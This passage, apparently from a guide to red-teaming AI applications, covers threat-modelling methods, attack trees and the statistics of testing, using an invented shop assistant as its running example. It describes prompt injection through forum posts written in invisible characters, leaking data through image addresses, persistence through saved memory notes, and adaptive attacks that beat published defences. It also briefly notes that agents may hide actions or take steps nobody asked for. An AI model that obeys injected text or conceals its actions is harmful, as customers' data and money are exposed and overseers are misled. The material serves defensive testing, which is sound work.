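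1. Foundation model: the model that the agents use.
2. Data operations: how the system stores and retrieves data, including prompts and search indexes.
3. Agent frameworks: the code that controls an agent's workflow and use of tools.
4. Deployment infrastructure: the servers and networks that everything runs on.
5. Evaluation and observability: logs, monitoring and human oversight.
6. Security and compliance: policies and legal duties, which apply to all the other layers.
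7. Agent ecosystem: how agents deal with people, other agents and outside systems.

A team lists the threats within each layer, then looks for failures that pass from one layer to another. OWASP researchers did this for the Model Context Protocol, the standard MCP servers follow. In the data layer, they found that someone could manipulate what the system retrieves. They also found that an attacker could impersonate a client program or pass off a rogue server as a legitimate one, and that logs might be incomplete or altered. Many of the threats crossed layers, and these would be easy to miss if a different team reviewed each layer.

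Shostack objects that MAESTRO neither uses nor matches the Four Question Framework, which he calls the industry standard, so he rates the effort to learn MAESTRO as "very high". The framework's questions are what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good job. He did not evaluate MAESTRO's detail or how distinct its threats are, so he gives a reason people may struggle to learn it but no evidence that it misses anything.

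No Starch Press says that industry and government use MAESTRO widely, and recommends combining it with other methods. The shop has only one agent, so for most of the seven layers its testers would be re-examining parts they have already covered. If the shop later divided the work between an email agent and a refund agent, MAESTRO would be worth the effort. The testers would then need to find out whether one agent can impersonate the other, and whether the logs show which agent started a payment.

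### The AI Kill Chain

Lists of threats don't show the order in which an attacker has to do things. Network defenders have long used the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into steps so that they can look for places to interrupt it. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* applies the idea to attacks on AI applications, in five stages:

1. **Recon:** the attacker learns how outside text reaches the model and what tools, memory and safeguards the application has. This often means sending harmless probes and studying the errors.
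2. **Poison:** the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it, such as a chat or a document that the application indexes.
3. **Hijack:** the model processes that input and its output begins to serve the attacker, for example by requesting a tool with details the attacker chose.
4. **Persist:** the attacker's text remains in the chat history, the saved memory or a shared store, where it can take effect again.
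5. **Impact:** something outside the model acts on its output, such as a payment system or a browser.

With agents, the attacker may be able to repeat the attack stages, which NVIDIA calls the iterate/pivot loop. They can poison more sources to reach other users, replace the agent's goals, or make the agent fetch new instructions each time it runs. In the shop assistant, a saved note might cause the model to look up a particular forum post in every session. The attacker could then change the assistant's behaviour by editing the post. Testers would miss this if they stopped after one session.

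NVIDIA illustrates the stages with an attack on a simple retrieval application. During recon, the attacker learns from the public documentation that the search index probably contains valuable documents, protected by access controls. By experimenting, the attacker also learns that the application indexes comments from a developer forum and that its web page has a weakness that might leak data. They also find that the model can read characters that are invisible on a screen.

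The attacker then poisons the index with a forum post that contains instructions in those invisible characters. When another user asks about the same topic, retrieval puts the post into the context window alongside internal documents. The hijacked model encodes the documents in a web address, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker's server when it displays the answer. The post stays in the index and can affect the next person who asks, so the attacker does nothing further to persist. NVIDIA's example doesn't include the iterate/pivot loop because this application follows a fixed series of steps.

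The shop's testers already had this route, from forum posts to displayed images, in their table. The stages also give them a way to test the defences in between. NVIDIA suggests removing invisible characters before indexing, and processing forum text and internal documents in separate calls to the model, so that a hijacked call has no secrets to send. It also suggests recording which passages went into each answer, removing web addresses from the output and restricting which sites the page can contact.

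If the indexer rejects their post, the testers know only that the first of these defences worked against that post. They can then insert the same text directly into the test index to see whether the later defences would hold if an attacker got past the indexer. The "persist" stage also adds a test that was not in the table, which is to check whether the indexer deletes its own copy of a hostile forum post when a moderator deletes the original.

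The stages are a poor fit for accidents, which have no attacker, and for some frauds. For example, a customer can lie convincingly about a broken kettle without poisoning or hijacking anything.

### An attack tree for an unauthorised refund

To build an attack tree, a team writes one harmful result at the top and asks what could bring it about. Some branches are alternatives, and any one of them is enough. Others contain several conditions that must all be true. For the shop, the tree might begin like this:

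**The shop pays a refund it does not owe, if any of these happens:**

- **A. The model requests an excluded refund.** This needs both:
  - an attacker's text that persuades the model, through chat, email, the forum or a saved note
  - a refund tool that doesn't check the written policy itself
- **B. Staff approve an excluded refund.** This needs both:
  - a misleading summary from the assistant
  - an approval screen that hides the original claim
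- **C. The claim is false.** This needs both:
  - a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle
  - no check on the photograph except the model's judgement
- **D. The shop pays a valid refund twice.** This needs both:
  - two requests for the same order at nearly the same time
  - a refund tool that looks for an earlier refund before the first payment appears in the records

Branch D gives a hypothesis that was not in the source-sink table: a customer with two chat sessions open can get one eligible order refunded twice. The table pairs chat with refunds, but the testers used that pair to ask whether a customer's text could make the model break the rules. Here the model follows the policy in both sessions. The fault is in the refund tool, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not fix it.

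Two testers can easily check for this flaw by logging in as the same invented customer, asking for the refund in separate sessions and confirming at the same moment. They repeat this several times because the result depends on timing. They succeed if the test payment system records two payments. Developers can fix the flaw by locking the order until the first refund is complete.

A team can also use the tree to decide what to fix first. If $c$ is the effort an attacker needs, then

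$$c_{\text{any}} = \min_i c_i, \qquad c_{\text{all}} = \sum_i c_i$$

where the first formula applies to alternatives and the second to conditions that must all be met. Suppose the testers guess that branch A would take an attacker eight hours, B twelve, C two and D one. The refund then costs the attacker one hour. Fixing D raises that only to two, because the attacker can switch to the photograph. Fixing A first would not raise it at all, even though prompt injection is the more famous problem. The hours are guesses, of course, and the testers should see whether a different guess would change the order.

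If the shop can rule out a condition, it can remove that condition's whole branch. If the refund tool checks every order against the written policy, branch A fails for all four sources, provided ordinary code can make that check. But the tree covers only one harmful result and has no branch for anything the team didn't think of.

### Choosing a method for the time available

The effort ratings below for PHANTOM-B, ATLAS, MAESTRO and OWASP's language model list are Shostack's. The others are rough estimates.

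| Method | Starting point | Effort | Output | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each part of the diagram | Medium, and more for a large diagram | Threats to each part | False or biased answers; parts missing from the diagram |
| PHANTOM-B | Each use of a model | Low | Questions about the model and how people rely on it | The steps of an attack |
| ATLAS | Known attack methods | High | Techniques, case studies and defences | New attacks; most accidents |
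| OWASP lists | Common risks | Low to learn, medium to use | Risks with scenarios and prevention advice | The owner's own priorities |
| MAESTRO | Layers of an agent system | Very high to learn, high to use | Threats within and between layers | Rules peculiar to the business |
| AI Kill Chain | Stages of an attack | Low | A sequence with places to interrupt it | Accidents; fraud that needs no malicious input |
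| Attack tree | One harmful result | Low for a single result | Alternative routes and what each one needs | Every other harmful result |

For a two-day test, PHANTOM-B and one attack tree are the best choice. The testers could spend an hour going through the eight prompts with a developer and another hour on a tree for the sink that could do the shop the most damage. That leaves most of the two days for attacks. Reading ATLAS properly would take too much of the time, and learning MAESTRO could take all of it.

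For a test of several weeks, the team should apply STRIDE at every trust boundary and use PHANTOM-B for the model. OWASP's agent list is a good check afterwards, and ATLAS is useful for looking up methods once the team has a promising hypothesis. If the team also wants a goal-led exercise, it can use the AI Kill Chain to help plan the exercise and to show defenders where they could have interrupted the attack. Researchers have run controlled studies of STRIDE, but the advice to combine these methods is a judgement based on what each one covers.

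Testers who start with a list may look only for what is on it, so it makes sense to draw the diagram and write the first hypotheses before opening any list. Testers can stop adding lists when a new one produces no hypothesis worth their time.

### How lists fail

A threat list can turn into a set of boxes to tick. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS as a remedy for this, because the consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Shared names do help when a company compares two tests or explains a finding to its suppliers. But ATLAS has 84 techniques, and a team could still tick them off too easily, for example by writing "prompt injection: tested" after one failed attempt in the chat.

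One way to prevent this is to require an attack hypothesis beside every entry. The team can mark a category as irrelevant if it gives a reason, such as "the shop has only one agent" for insecure communication between agents. An entry marked "tested" should point to a named source, a named sink and a record of the attempts.

Teams can also waste time arguing over labels. Suppose an email makes the assistant look up a customer's address and send it to a stranger. In OWASP's list for language models, this involves prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. In the agent list, it could be goal hijacking, tool misuse or privilege abuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines tool misuse to include cases where poisoned inputs cause an agent to misuse a legitimate tool, so the definitions overlap.

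Shostack tries to avoid the problem by telling people to use PHANTOM-B's entries as prompts for finding threats, not as categories for sorting them. He accepts that a team may find a real threat that fits none of the eight. Testers can use any list this way by writing down what happened first and adding labels afterwards if the client needs them. If two people disagree about a label, they can include both.

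The most expensive flaws may depend on rules that only one business has. Suppose the shop accepts gift cards and lets the assistant refund an order to any bank card in the customer's name. A thief could buy a kettle with a stolen gift card, return it unopened and receive clean money. The order is real, the return meets the policy, and the assistant does what its developers intended. None of the published lists includes a rule about gift cards, and a tester who knows a lot about AI may never think of this trick. The people who handle the shop's refunds have probably seen it before, so the testers should ask them how customers cheat.

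## Testing when the same input can give different results

The shop's testers now have a list of attack hypotheses to test. In ordinary software, an exploit that fails once will usually fail again until something changes. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a forum post that had no effect in one chat may work in the next. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that attacking AI is closer to social engineering than to the repeatable exploits of traditional security, and that Google's red team had to start thinking in probabilities.

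One example is the second hypothesis on the list, that an outsider's forum post can make the assistant leak another customer's home address through an image.

### A test for one hypothesis

As a harmless first test, the testers' post tries to make the assistant display an image from their own server, with a random code word in the image's address. If the server log shows a request containing the code word, a stranger's text has made a customer's browser send it, without sending any personal data. The testers then try to obtain the invented home address in a test customer's record.

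A harmless goal also helps testers distinguish two reasons an attack can fail. The model may ignore instructions in a forum post, or it may follow them until one looks dangerous. In the second case, an attacker could still succeed by making the harmful step look routine.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the 100 test scenarios in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) around this idea. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking tool's result is meant to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. The researchers add that steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals can amount to a ransomware attack.

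Before they plant anything, the testers ask 20 ordinary questions about kettles and count the replies that contain an image from a site the shop hasn't approved. There should be none. They repeat this with a harmless forum post of similar length, so they can later separate the effect of the instructions from that of the extra text. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of an online guide called the AI Exchange, recommends a baseline because a tester without one can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. After a fix, the testers can ask the same questions again to check that the assistant still answers them.

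The test copy should have the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as the live service. Research results often come from a different set-up. For example, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini defences outside the model for their main results. That makes sense for comparing models, but the results don't predict what would happen to a finished product.

The testers also need to check what the system did, because its reply may not show that an attack worked. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. One fake marketing email, for example, tries to make an agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which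 would look normal to the user. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked the agent's actions and a model judged its final reply.

At the shop, the code word in the server log proves that the assistant took the action. The transcript could mislead the testers, because the assistant may hide an action or claim one it never took.

OWASP advises testers to pair each attack with its own automatic check where they can, but a check can match too much. In one of its examples, the attack asks for someone's phone number and the check searches for any series of digits, so an order number would also trigger it. Checking for a unique code word avoids this problem, but the check must still recognise the word if the model has encoded it to fit into a web address.

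### Testing the layers one at a time

OWASP's procedure for prompt injection has nine steps. Testers collect known attacks, adapt them to the application and pair them with checks that detect whether they succeed. They add indirect routes and variations in wording, then run the full set several times. They assess the harm from each successful attack, decide whether that harm is acceptable, and rerun the test regularly.

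A team could follow all nine steps and still end up with 20 failed attempts and no idea why they failed. OWASP's separate advice on agents and retrieval systems helps with this, because it has testers examine each layer by itself. For the forum post, that could look like this:

| Layer | What the testers do | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Indexer | Post on the test forum, wait, and look for the text in the index | Whether the post gets in, and whether anything has changed it |
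| Retriever | Send the 20 kettle questions straight to the search component | How often the post comes back |
| Model | Ask the questions in the chat and count only the runs in which the post came back | How often the model follows it |
| Tool gateway | Request order records directly, using a test customer's login | Which records, and how much of each, the gateway returns |
| Chat page | Give the page a fixed reply that contains the marker image | Whether the browser requests the image |

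Testers should run the post through the real indexer instead of pasting it into a prompt, which would miss changes the indexer may make, such as splitting a long post in two or stripping out its links. OWASP also suggests forging details such as the author's name. The shop's testers could post under the display name "Shop Support" and check whether the name makes the model more likely to rely on the post.

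Querying the retriever directly can reveal a leak that doesn't appear in the chat. If a customer's search returns an internal article on refund limits, the retriever has failed, even if the model doesn't use the article.

The tool gateway is the code that receives the model's requests and decides whether to carry them out. In the shop assistant, it is part of the tool runner. The testers log in as one invented customer and request another customer's order directly from the gateway, without involving the model. If the gateway returns the order, the shop has an ordinary access control flaw. A rule in the system prompt may make the model less likely to request the order, but it doesn't stop the gateway from returning it.

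These results help to locate the fault. Suppose 20 full attempts at the marker attack all fail. The layer tests show that the post came back for 6 of the 20 questions, that the model followed it in 4 of 20 runs where it was present, and that the page always requested the image. The expected success rate is then

$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.06$$

An attack that works 6% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about 29% of the time, so the testers may have been unlucky. If the retriever had never returned the post, the 20 failures would be no evidence about the model. The calculation also suggests making the page block images from unapproved sites, which would reduce the last factor to zero whatever the model does.

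### What repeated attempts can show

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once and a 36% chance of seeing only failures.

Testers can also use the formula to work out how high the success rate could plausibly be when every attempt fails. If 60 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be about 5%, because an attack with that rate would fail 60 times in a row in roughly one test out of 20. Statisticians call this rate a 95% upper bound, and it is close to $3/n$ for $n$ attempts when $n$ is more than a few.

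| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 5% attack succeed | Highest plausible rate if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 1% |

When some attempts do succeed, the testers should report a range. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

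Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in 60 attempts give an observed rate of 5% and an interval from about 1.7% to 13.7%. Reporting only "5%" implies more precision than the test provides.

The same caution applies after a fix. Suppose the shop rewrites its system prompt and the next 60 attempts all fail. Even if the rewrite had no effect, three successes placed at random among the 120 attempts would all land in the first 60 about 12% of the time. The shop would need more attempts to show that the new wording helped.

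A success rate also needs to specify whether it is per attempt, per chat or over several attempts. In the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 3% of some 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Yet all 22 models failed at least once on every behaviour the organisers targeted, and on a subset of the data, the success rate against most models came close to 100% within 10 queries. Someone could honestly describe the same competition with either figure. For the shop, even a low rate per chat may be serious. If a thousand customers ask about kettles and the post works in 5% of chats, it works on about 50 of them.

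Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible. They add that the attacks have to suit the application's subject. If the shop's testers used a general set of attacks about chemistry and malware, they would learn little about how the application handles refunds.

### Attempts that are not independent

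The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Suppose instead that the post works every time a customer asks about cracked kettles and never when they ask one of 19 other questions. Its average success rate across the 20 questions is 5%, so the formula gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. But a tester who picks one of the questions at random and keeps repeating it has only a 5% chance of seeing a success, no matter how many times they repeat it.

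It is therefore better to ask 12 questions five times each than one question 60 times. Even then, the 60 attempts may provide less information than 60 independent ones. Survey statisticians have a correction for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of repeats per question, and $\rho$ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 60 attempts count as only 20 independent ones. After a clean result, the true rate could then be as high as about 14%, rather than 5%.

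Data from a public challenge suggest that the difference matters in practice. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that eventually beat one type of text classifier averaged 89 failed submissions before their first success, with a spread of 426. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the spread would be about the same as the average. Some teams evidently found the task far easier than others. The average also leaves out teams that never succeeded.

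One attempt can also affect the next. If the assistant saves a note during the third attempt, that note may change the result of the fourth, so the testers should restore the original notes and open a new session before each attempt. The model's provider may also update it during the test. When the testers compare two versions of a post, they should alternate between them. If they ran one version on Monday and the other on Friday, they might mistake the effect of an update for the effect of the wording.

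### Attackers who learn from failure

A real attacker will read the reply to a failed post, guess what went wrong and change the post instead of sending the same one 60 times. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the formula for independent attempts as a baseline for this kind of attacker, since any success beyond what it predicts suggests that learning helped the attacker.

The gain can be large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 published defences mentioned earlier, used automated attacks that generate new text, score the results, keep what works best and try again. One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model won't lose track of it. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this type, while this adaptive search succeeded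 more than 95% of the time.

Another defence, called MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text. The adaptive search beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when it had full details. The shop should therefore tell its testers about its defences, because testing without those details could overstate the protection against an attacker who works out the design.

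Kurakin and colleagues found that the strength of the attacker also matters. Their system runs 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see the best attempts so far. In one set of runs against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, three weaker attacking models broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries each. The strongest attacking model broke 13 within the same limit and 34 within 320 tries.

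Zero successes in 100 would ordinarily suggest a true rate below about 3%. That bound was reasonable for the weaker attackers, but it accounts only for chance in the sample, not for a better attacker. The strongest attacker also did better when it could learn from one scenario to the next. Against the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, it broke 66 scenarios with a fixed list of strategies and 95 when it could add each success to its list.

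These numbers are for the models without their outside defences. In a smaller test with the defences switched on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against another older Gemini model, with at most 25 tries on each. The shop can't use any of these rates for its own assistant, but its testers can say who the attacker was when they report their own results, for example "no successes in 60 attempts by two testers who knew the design and had two days to adapt".

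### Single messages and long conversations

Many of these results come from attacks that get only one chance to influence the model. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the attacker planted text once and the agent had one turn to respond, although it could use several tools in that turn. Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next turn. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker has had less training on attacks over several turns and on inputs that combine text with other media.

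OWASP tells testers to test single messages and long conversations separately, because a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. It gives no measurements, but there are good reasons to expect this. An attacker can make each request go slightly further than the last one the assistant accepted, and the assistant's earlier replies stay in the context window as examples of what it has agreed to. OWASP also recommends testing what happens when the context window fills up. The shop's application might drop the oldest text to make room, and the testers should check that it doesn't drop the refund policy.

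Long conversations matter most for the customer, who can respond to everything the assistant writes. An outsider with one forum post can't do that, though a series of emails or a saved note might have a similar effect.

The testers should count a ten-message conversation as one attempt and, if it succeeds, record the message at which it did. To find out whether the conversation's length helped, they can compare it with a batch of ten separate single messages. A comparison with only one message would give the conversation ten times as many chances to succeed.

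### People and automated tools

With so many repetitions and variations to run, the shop may want to automate the work. The largest comparison with manual testing uses data from Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, many of which ask the user to extract a secret from a language model. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. They solved 69.5% when they automated at least part of the work and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

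This was not an experiment. Users chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled or more determined. They also made far more attempts, averaging about 473 in an automated session and 8 in a manual one. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, probably because few people bother to write a script for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. (The researchers call the manual solutions 5.2 times faster, but those medians differ by a factor of nearly eight.)

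In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers as a group succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. More than 500 people entered the study's competition, so this result doesn't show what two hired testers could do. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

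Other comparisons favour automation. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with its own automated method, using the same number of queries to one open model. The experts found 12 vulnerabilities and the automated method found 47. Some of these would not count at the shop. In one case of "data exfiltration", the model made up realistic personal details rather than revealing a customer's record.

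OpenAI reports a wider gap for GPT-Red. In an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%.

| Study | People | Automated method | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% of challenges | 69.5% of challenges | Users chose their own method |
| Nasr and colleagues | 100% of a selected set | 69% of the same set | Hundreds of people against one search method |
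| Wei and colleagues | 12 vulnerabilities | 47 vulnerabilities | Three experts, one model, and the researchers' own method |
| OpenAI | 13% of scenarios | 84% of scenarios | OpenAI's own tool and model |

Automated attackers have probably improved since early 2025, but these studies are too different to show by how much. Kurakin and colleagues think that human testing may be close to its limit against the newest models, because attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those old attacks against other models, so the result doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could adapt to the new ones.

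There is also less evidence about agents than about chatbots. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that automated attacks on realistic agents with tools have been studied comparatively little. None of the figures in the table comes from a business with its own refund rules.

The shop would do best to have a person write the hypothesis and look for a first attack that works, then have a tool repeat it with other questions, customers and wording. Mulla and colleagues recommend a similar approach. Some tools now do more of the planning. Dreadnode's agent, described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), turns a goal written in plain language into attack scripts, runs them and records what it has tried. That record would be useful, but a person still has to choose a goal that matters to the shop.

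Automated testers also need containment, because an agent may take steps nobody asked for, as ZwillGen found in its own tests. The shop should run any testing agent on a network that can reach only the test copy, the test mailboxes and the model behind the agent, with limits that the agent cannot change.

### When the automatic grader is wrong

A tool that makes thousands of attempts needs something to decide which of them worked. Many teams use another model as the grader, and its mistakes can distort the results. If the grader catches a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, the rate it reports is

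$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose an attack works 3% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, it flags 27 successes and nearly 50 failures, so the reported success rate is more than twice the true rate. A single accuracy figure can hide this error. Wei and colleagues report 89% accuracy for their detector, but a grader that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate in this example.

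Graders can also disagree. Mulla and colleagues had two models identify the automated sessions in the Crucible data. One identified 580 and the other 881. Judging whether an assistant's advice would mislead a customer is probably harder than judging whether a session was automated. If a grader gives a score, someone also has to choose the pass mark. Dziemian and colleagues required more than 7 out of 10, based on experience from earlier competitions, but did not tune that threshold on their own data.

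An attacker's text may fool the grader as well as the assistant, since both are models. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

Checks written in ordinary code can fail in different ways. When Kurakin and colleagues compared the text in a tool call with the text the attacker wanted, they looked at which characters it contained but not how they were arranged, so an order number with two digits swapped would count as a perfect match. The shop's testers should require the exact code word and try their check on a few known successes and failures before relying on it.

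A server log, a test mailbox or a payment record can settle most of the shop's hypotheses without a model as a grader. For the rest, such as false advice in a reply, a person should read every transcript that the grader flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. If the person reads 60 unflagged transcripts and finds no missed successes, up to about 5% of the unflagged attempts could still be successes that the grader missed.

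## Rating findings and deciding when to stop

Suppose the shop's testers have finished their two weeks. In 9 of 60 attempts, their forum post made the assistant display an image whose web address contained another customer's home address. (These results, like the shop, are invented.) The testers have to work out why the attack succeeded before the shop can decide what to fix first.

### Tracing a success to its cause

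Most successful attacks on an AI application have more than one cause, and testing each layer separately helps to find them. Suppose a chat application leaks a customer's data after its model reads a forum post. The leak stops when the testers remove the post, so the model was following it. The tool runner returns only the logged-in customer's orders, so no permission check is missing. But the chat page loads the testers' image even when they replace the model's reply with fixed text that links to it. The leak therefore needed both a model that followed a stranger's text and a page that loads images from anywhere.

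Another result has a different cause, a missing permission check. In 4 of 60 attempts, a stranger's email made the assistant look up a customer's order, although it never sent the customer's address out. The testers confirmed that the check is missing by sending the same lookup directly to the tool runner from a run that handles a stranger's email, and the tool runner accepted it.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Who can fix it | How to check the fix |
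|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows outside text | The attack stops when testers remove the text | The model's provider; the shop can only change the model, the prompt or what the model reads | Many attempts before and after, comparing the rates |
| A missing permission check | The tool runner accepts a forbidden request that testers send directly | The shop's back-end developers, or the supplier if the check belongs in the connector | The same request, which should now fail every time |
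| Unsafe handling of output | The page or another program acts on a fixed reply | The developers of that page or program | The same reply, which should now do nothing |

Prompt injection is a cause of both findings, but the shop rents its model from a provider who may never fix that problem completely. The shop's own web developers could probably block images from unapproved sites in an afternoon. The testers should record every cause and recommend starting with the fix that ordinary code can enforce. They should still tell the provider about the prompt injection, because other companies build on the same model.

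### How small findings combine

Suppose a customer wants a refund on an order that the refund policy excludes. She writes a forum post about a kettle. When a second customer asks the assistant about that kettle, it retrieves the post and, as a result, saves a note that the first customer's order qualifies for an exception. Later, a staff member asks the assistant to process the week's outstanding refunds. The assistant reads the note and includes the first customer's order, and the refund tool pays because staff may override the policy.

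Each of these steps looks minor on its own. Forum posts are supposed to influence answers, notes are supposed to last, and the staff override is a deliberate feature. Microsoft's severity ratings for Windows include a rule for part of this problem. If a flaw can combine with intended behaviour to do something more serious, it gets the more serious rating. The shop would therefore rate the note flaw as an unauthorised payment. It should treat combinations of two flaws the same way, although the Windows rule doesn't mention them.

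The success rates can also mislead. The testers got a note saved in 3 of 60 chats and, with the note in place, a refund in 6 of 40 staff sessions. Multiplying 5% by 15% gives less than 1%, which would be right if both steps had to work on a single try. But the note stays until someone deletes it, so the attacker needs only one success at each step. After 60 chats about kettles, followed by 20 staff sessions, the chance of a refund is about

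$$\left(1-0.95^{60}\right)\left(1-0.85^{20}\right)\approx 0.92$$

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the note. OWASP describes a slower attack of the same kind in its scoring guide for agents. Over several weeks, an attacker plants harmless-looking preferences in a marketing agent's memory, until a request for a promotional post produces an article with malicious links.

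Testers should run the whole chain at least once without inserting anything by hand. If they write the note themselves, they may show only that the assistant would follow a note it would never have saved. They should also look for a link that other chains share. Ordinary code that kept notes from customers' sessions out of staff sessions would break this chain and every other one that passes through the same point.

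### Impact, likelihood and scale

In its threat modelling guidance, Microsoft uses impact to set a failure's priority and likelihood to shape the response. A severe failure needs attention even if it is rare. People can review rare cases by hand, but a failure that happens constantly needs an automatic control.

Microsoft rejects the older practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a low likelihood can make a severe risk look small. At two billion interactions a day, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions happens

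$$2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}000$$

times a day. The shop assistant might have a thousand chats a day, so the same failure would occur about once in three years. The argument from scale is much weaker for a small company.

The example also involves multiplication. The mistake it exposes is looking at the rate per interaction and forgetting how many interactions there are. If a team includes the volume, it can estimate an expected loss:

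$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of interactions in a month, $p$ is the chance of the failure in each one and $c$ is the cost each time. This is the best case for multiplying, since the shop has a limited budget and many of its losses are just money. Suppose customers use two chat sessions to get a £40 refund twice, and do so 100 times a month, while the note chain costs £200 twice a month. The double refund costs £4,000 a month and the chain £400. If the shop looked only at the size of each loss, it would fix the chain first and lose more money.

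But the method depends on $p$, which is usually the least reliable number. Testers measure it under conditions they chose, and an attacker will look for conditions that work better. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the attacks, so the likelihood is high wherever an attacker can write to the model directly. For indirect attacks, the likelihood depends on whether someone can plant the text unnoticed. Expected loss also measures the harm from a leaked home address in money, which makes little sense when the customer has a violent former partner.

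Even Microsoft doesn't separate the two completely. Its severity table for AI systems gives a lower rating to an attack that needs a click from the victim, and the company also considers how easy an attack is to carry out. A sensible compromise is for the shop to sort findings by the worst harm they could do, then by expected loss within each level. The address leak comes first, and the double refund comes before the note chain.

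### What an agent adds to the rating

For agents, OWASP recommends also considering autonomy (how much the agent can do before a person sees it), persistence across sessions, spread to other agents, and irreversibility. The shop has only one agent, but its notes can carry an effect from one person's session to another's. The shop may be able to recover a refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger.

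OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, turns similar judgements into a number. It starts with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

$B$ is the CVSS score. $F$ is the total for ten factors, including autonomy, tools and persistence, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ is 0.97 when a working demonstration exists, and $M$ ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. If the testers give the note flaw a CVSS score of 5.0 and the assistant's factors add up to 6, the result with weak defences is $5 + 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.97 = 7.91$, which raises the flaw from medium to high.

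When most of a score comes from the agent's powers, OWASP advises restricting those powers instead of only patching the flaw. For the shop, that could mean giving the agent a shorter memory or fewer tools in each session. OWASP also warns against averaging scores and against treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4, since both are critical.

OWASP says the added factors can change the order of findings, but testers would have to score those factors separately for each finding. If they use the same factors, maturity and defences for every finding in one application, a higher CVSS score always produces a higher result. For example, the double refund doesn't depend on the model's memory, so it should get no points for persistence. Irreversibility isn't one of the ten factors, so the testers must record it elsewhere. The lowest value for $M$ is provisional because OWASP has yet to check it against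 data from real systems. For a small shop, a sentence on each of the four considerations is probably more useful than the score.

### Which findings count as vulnerabilities

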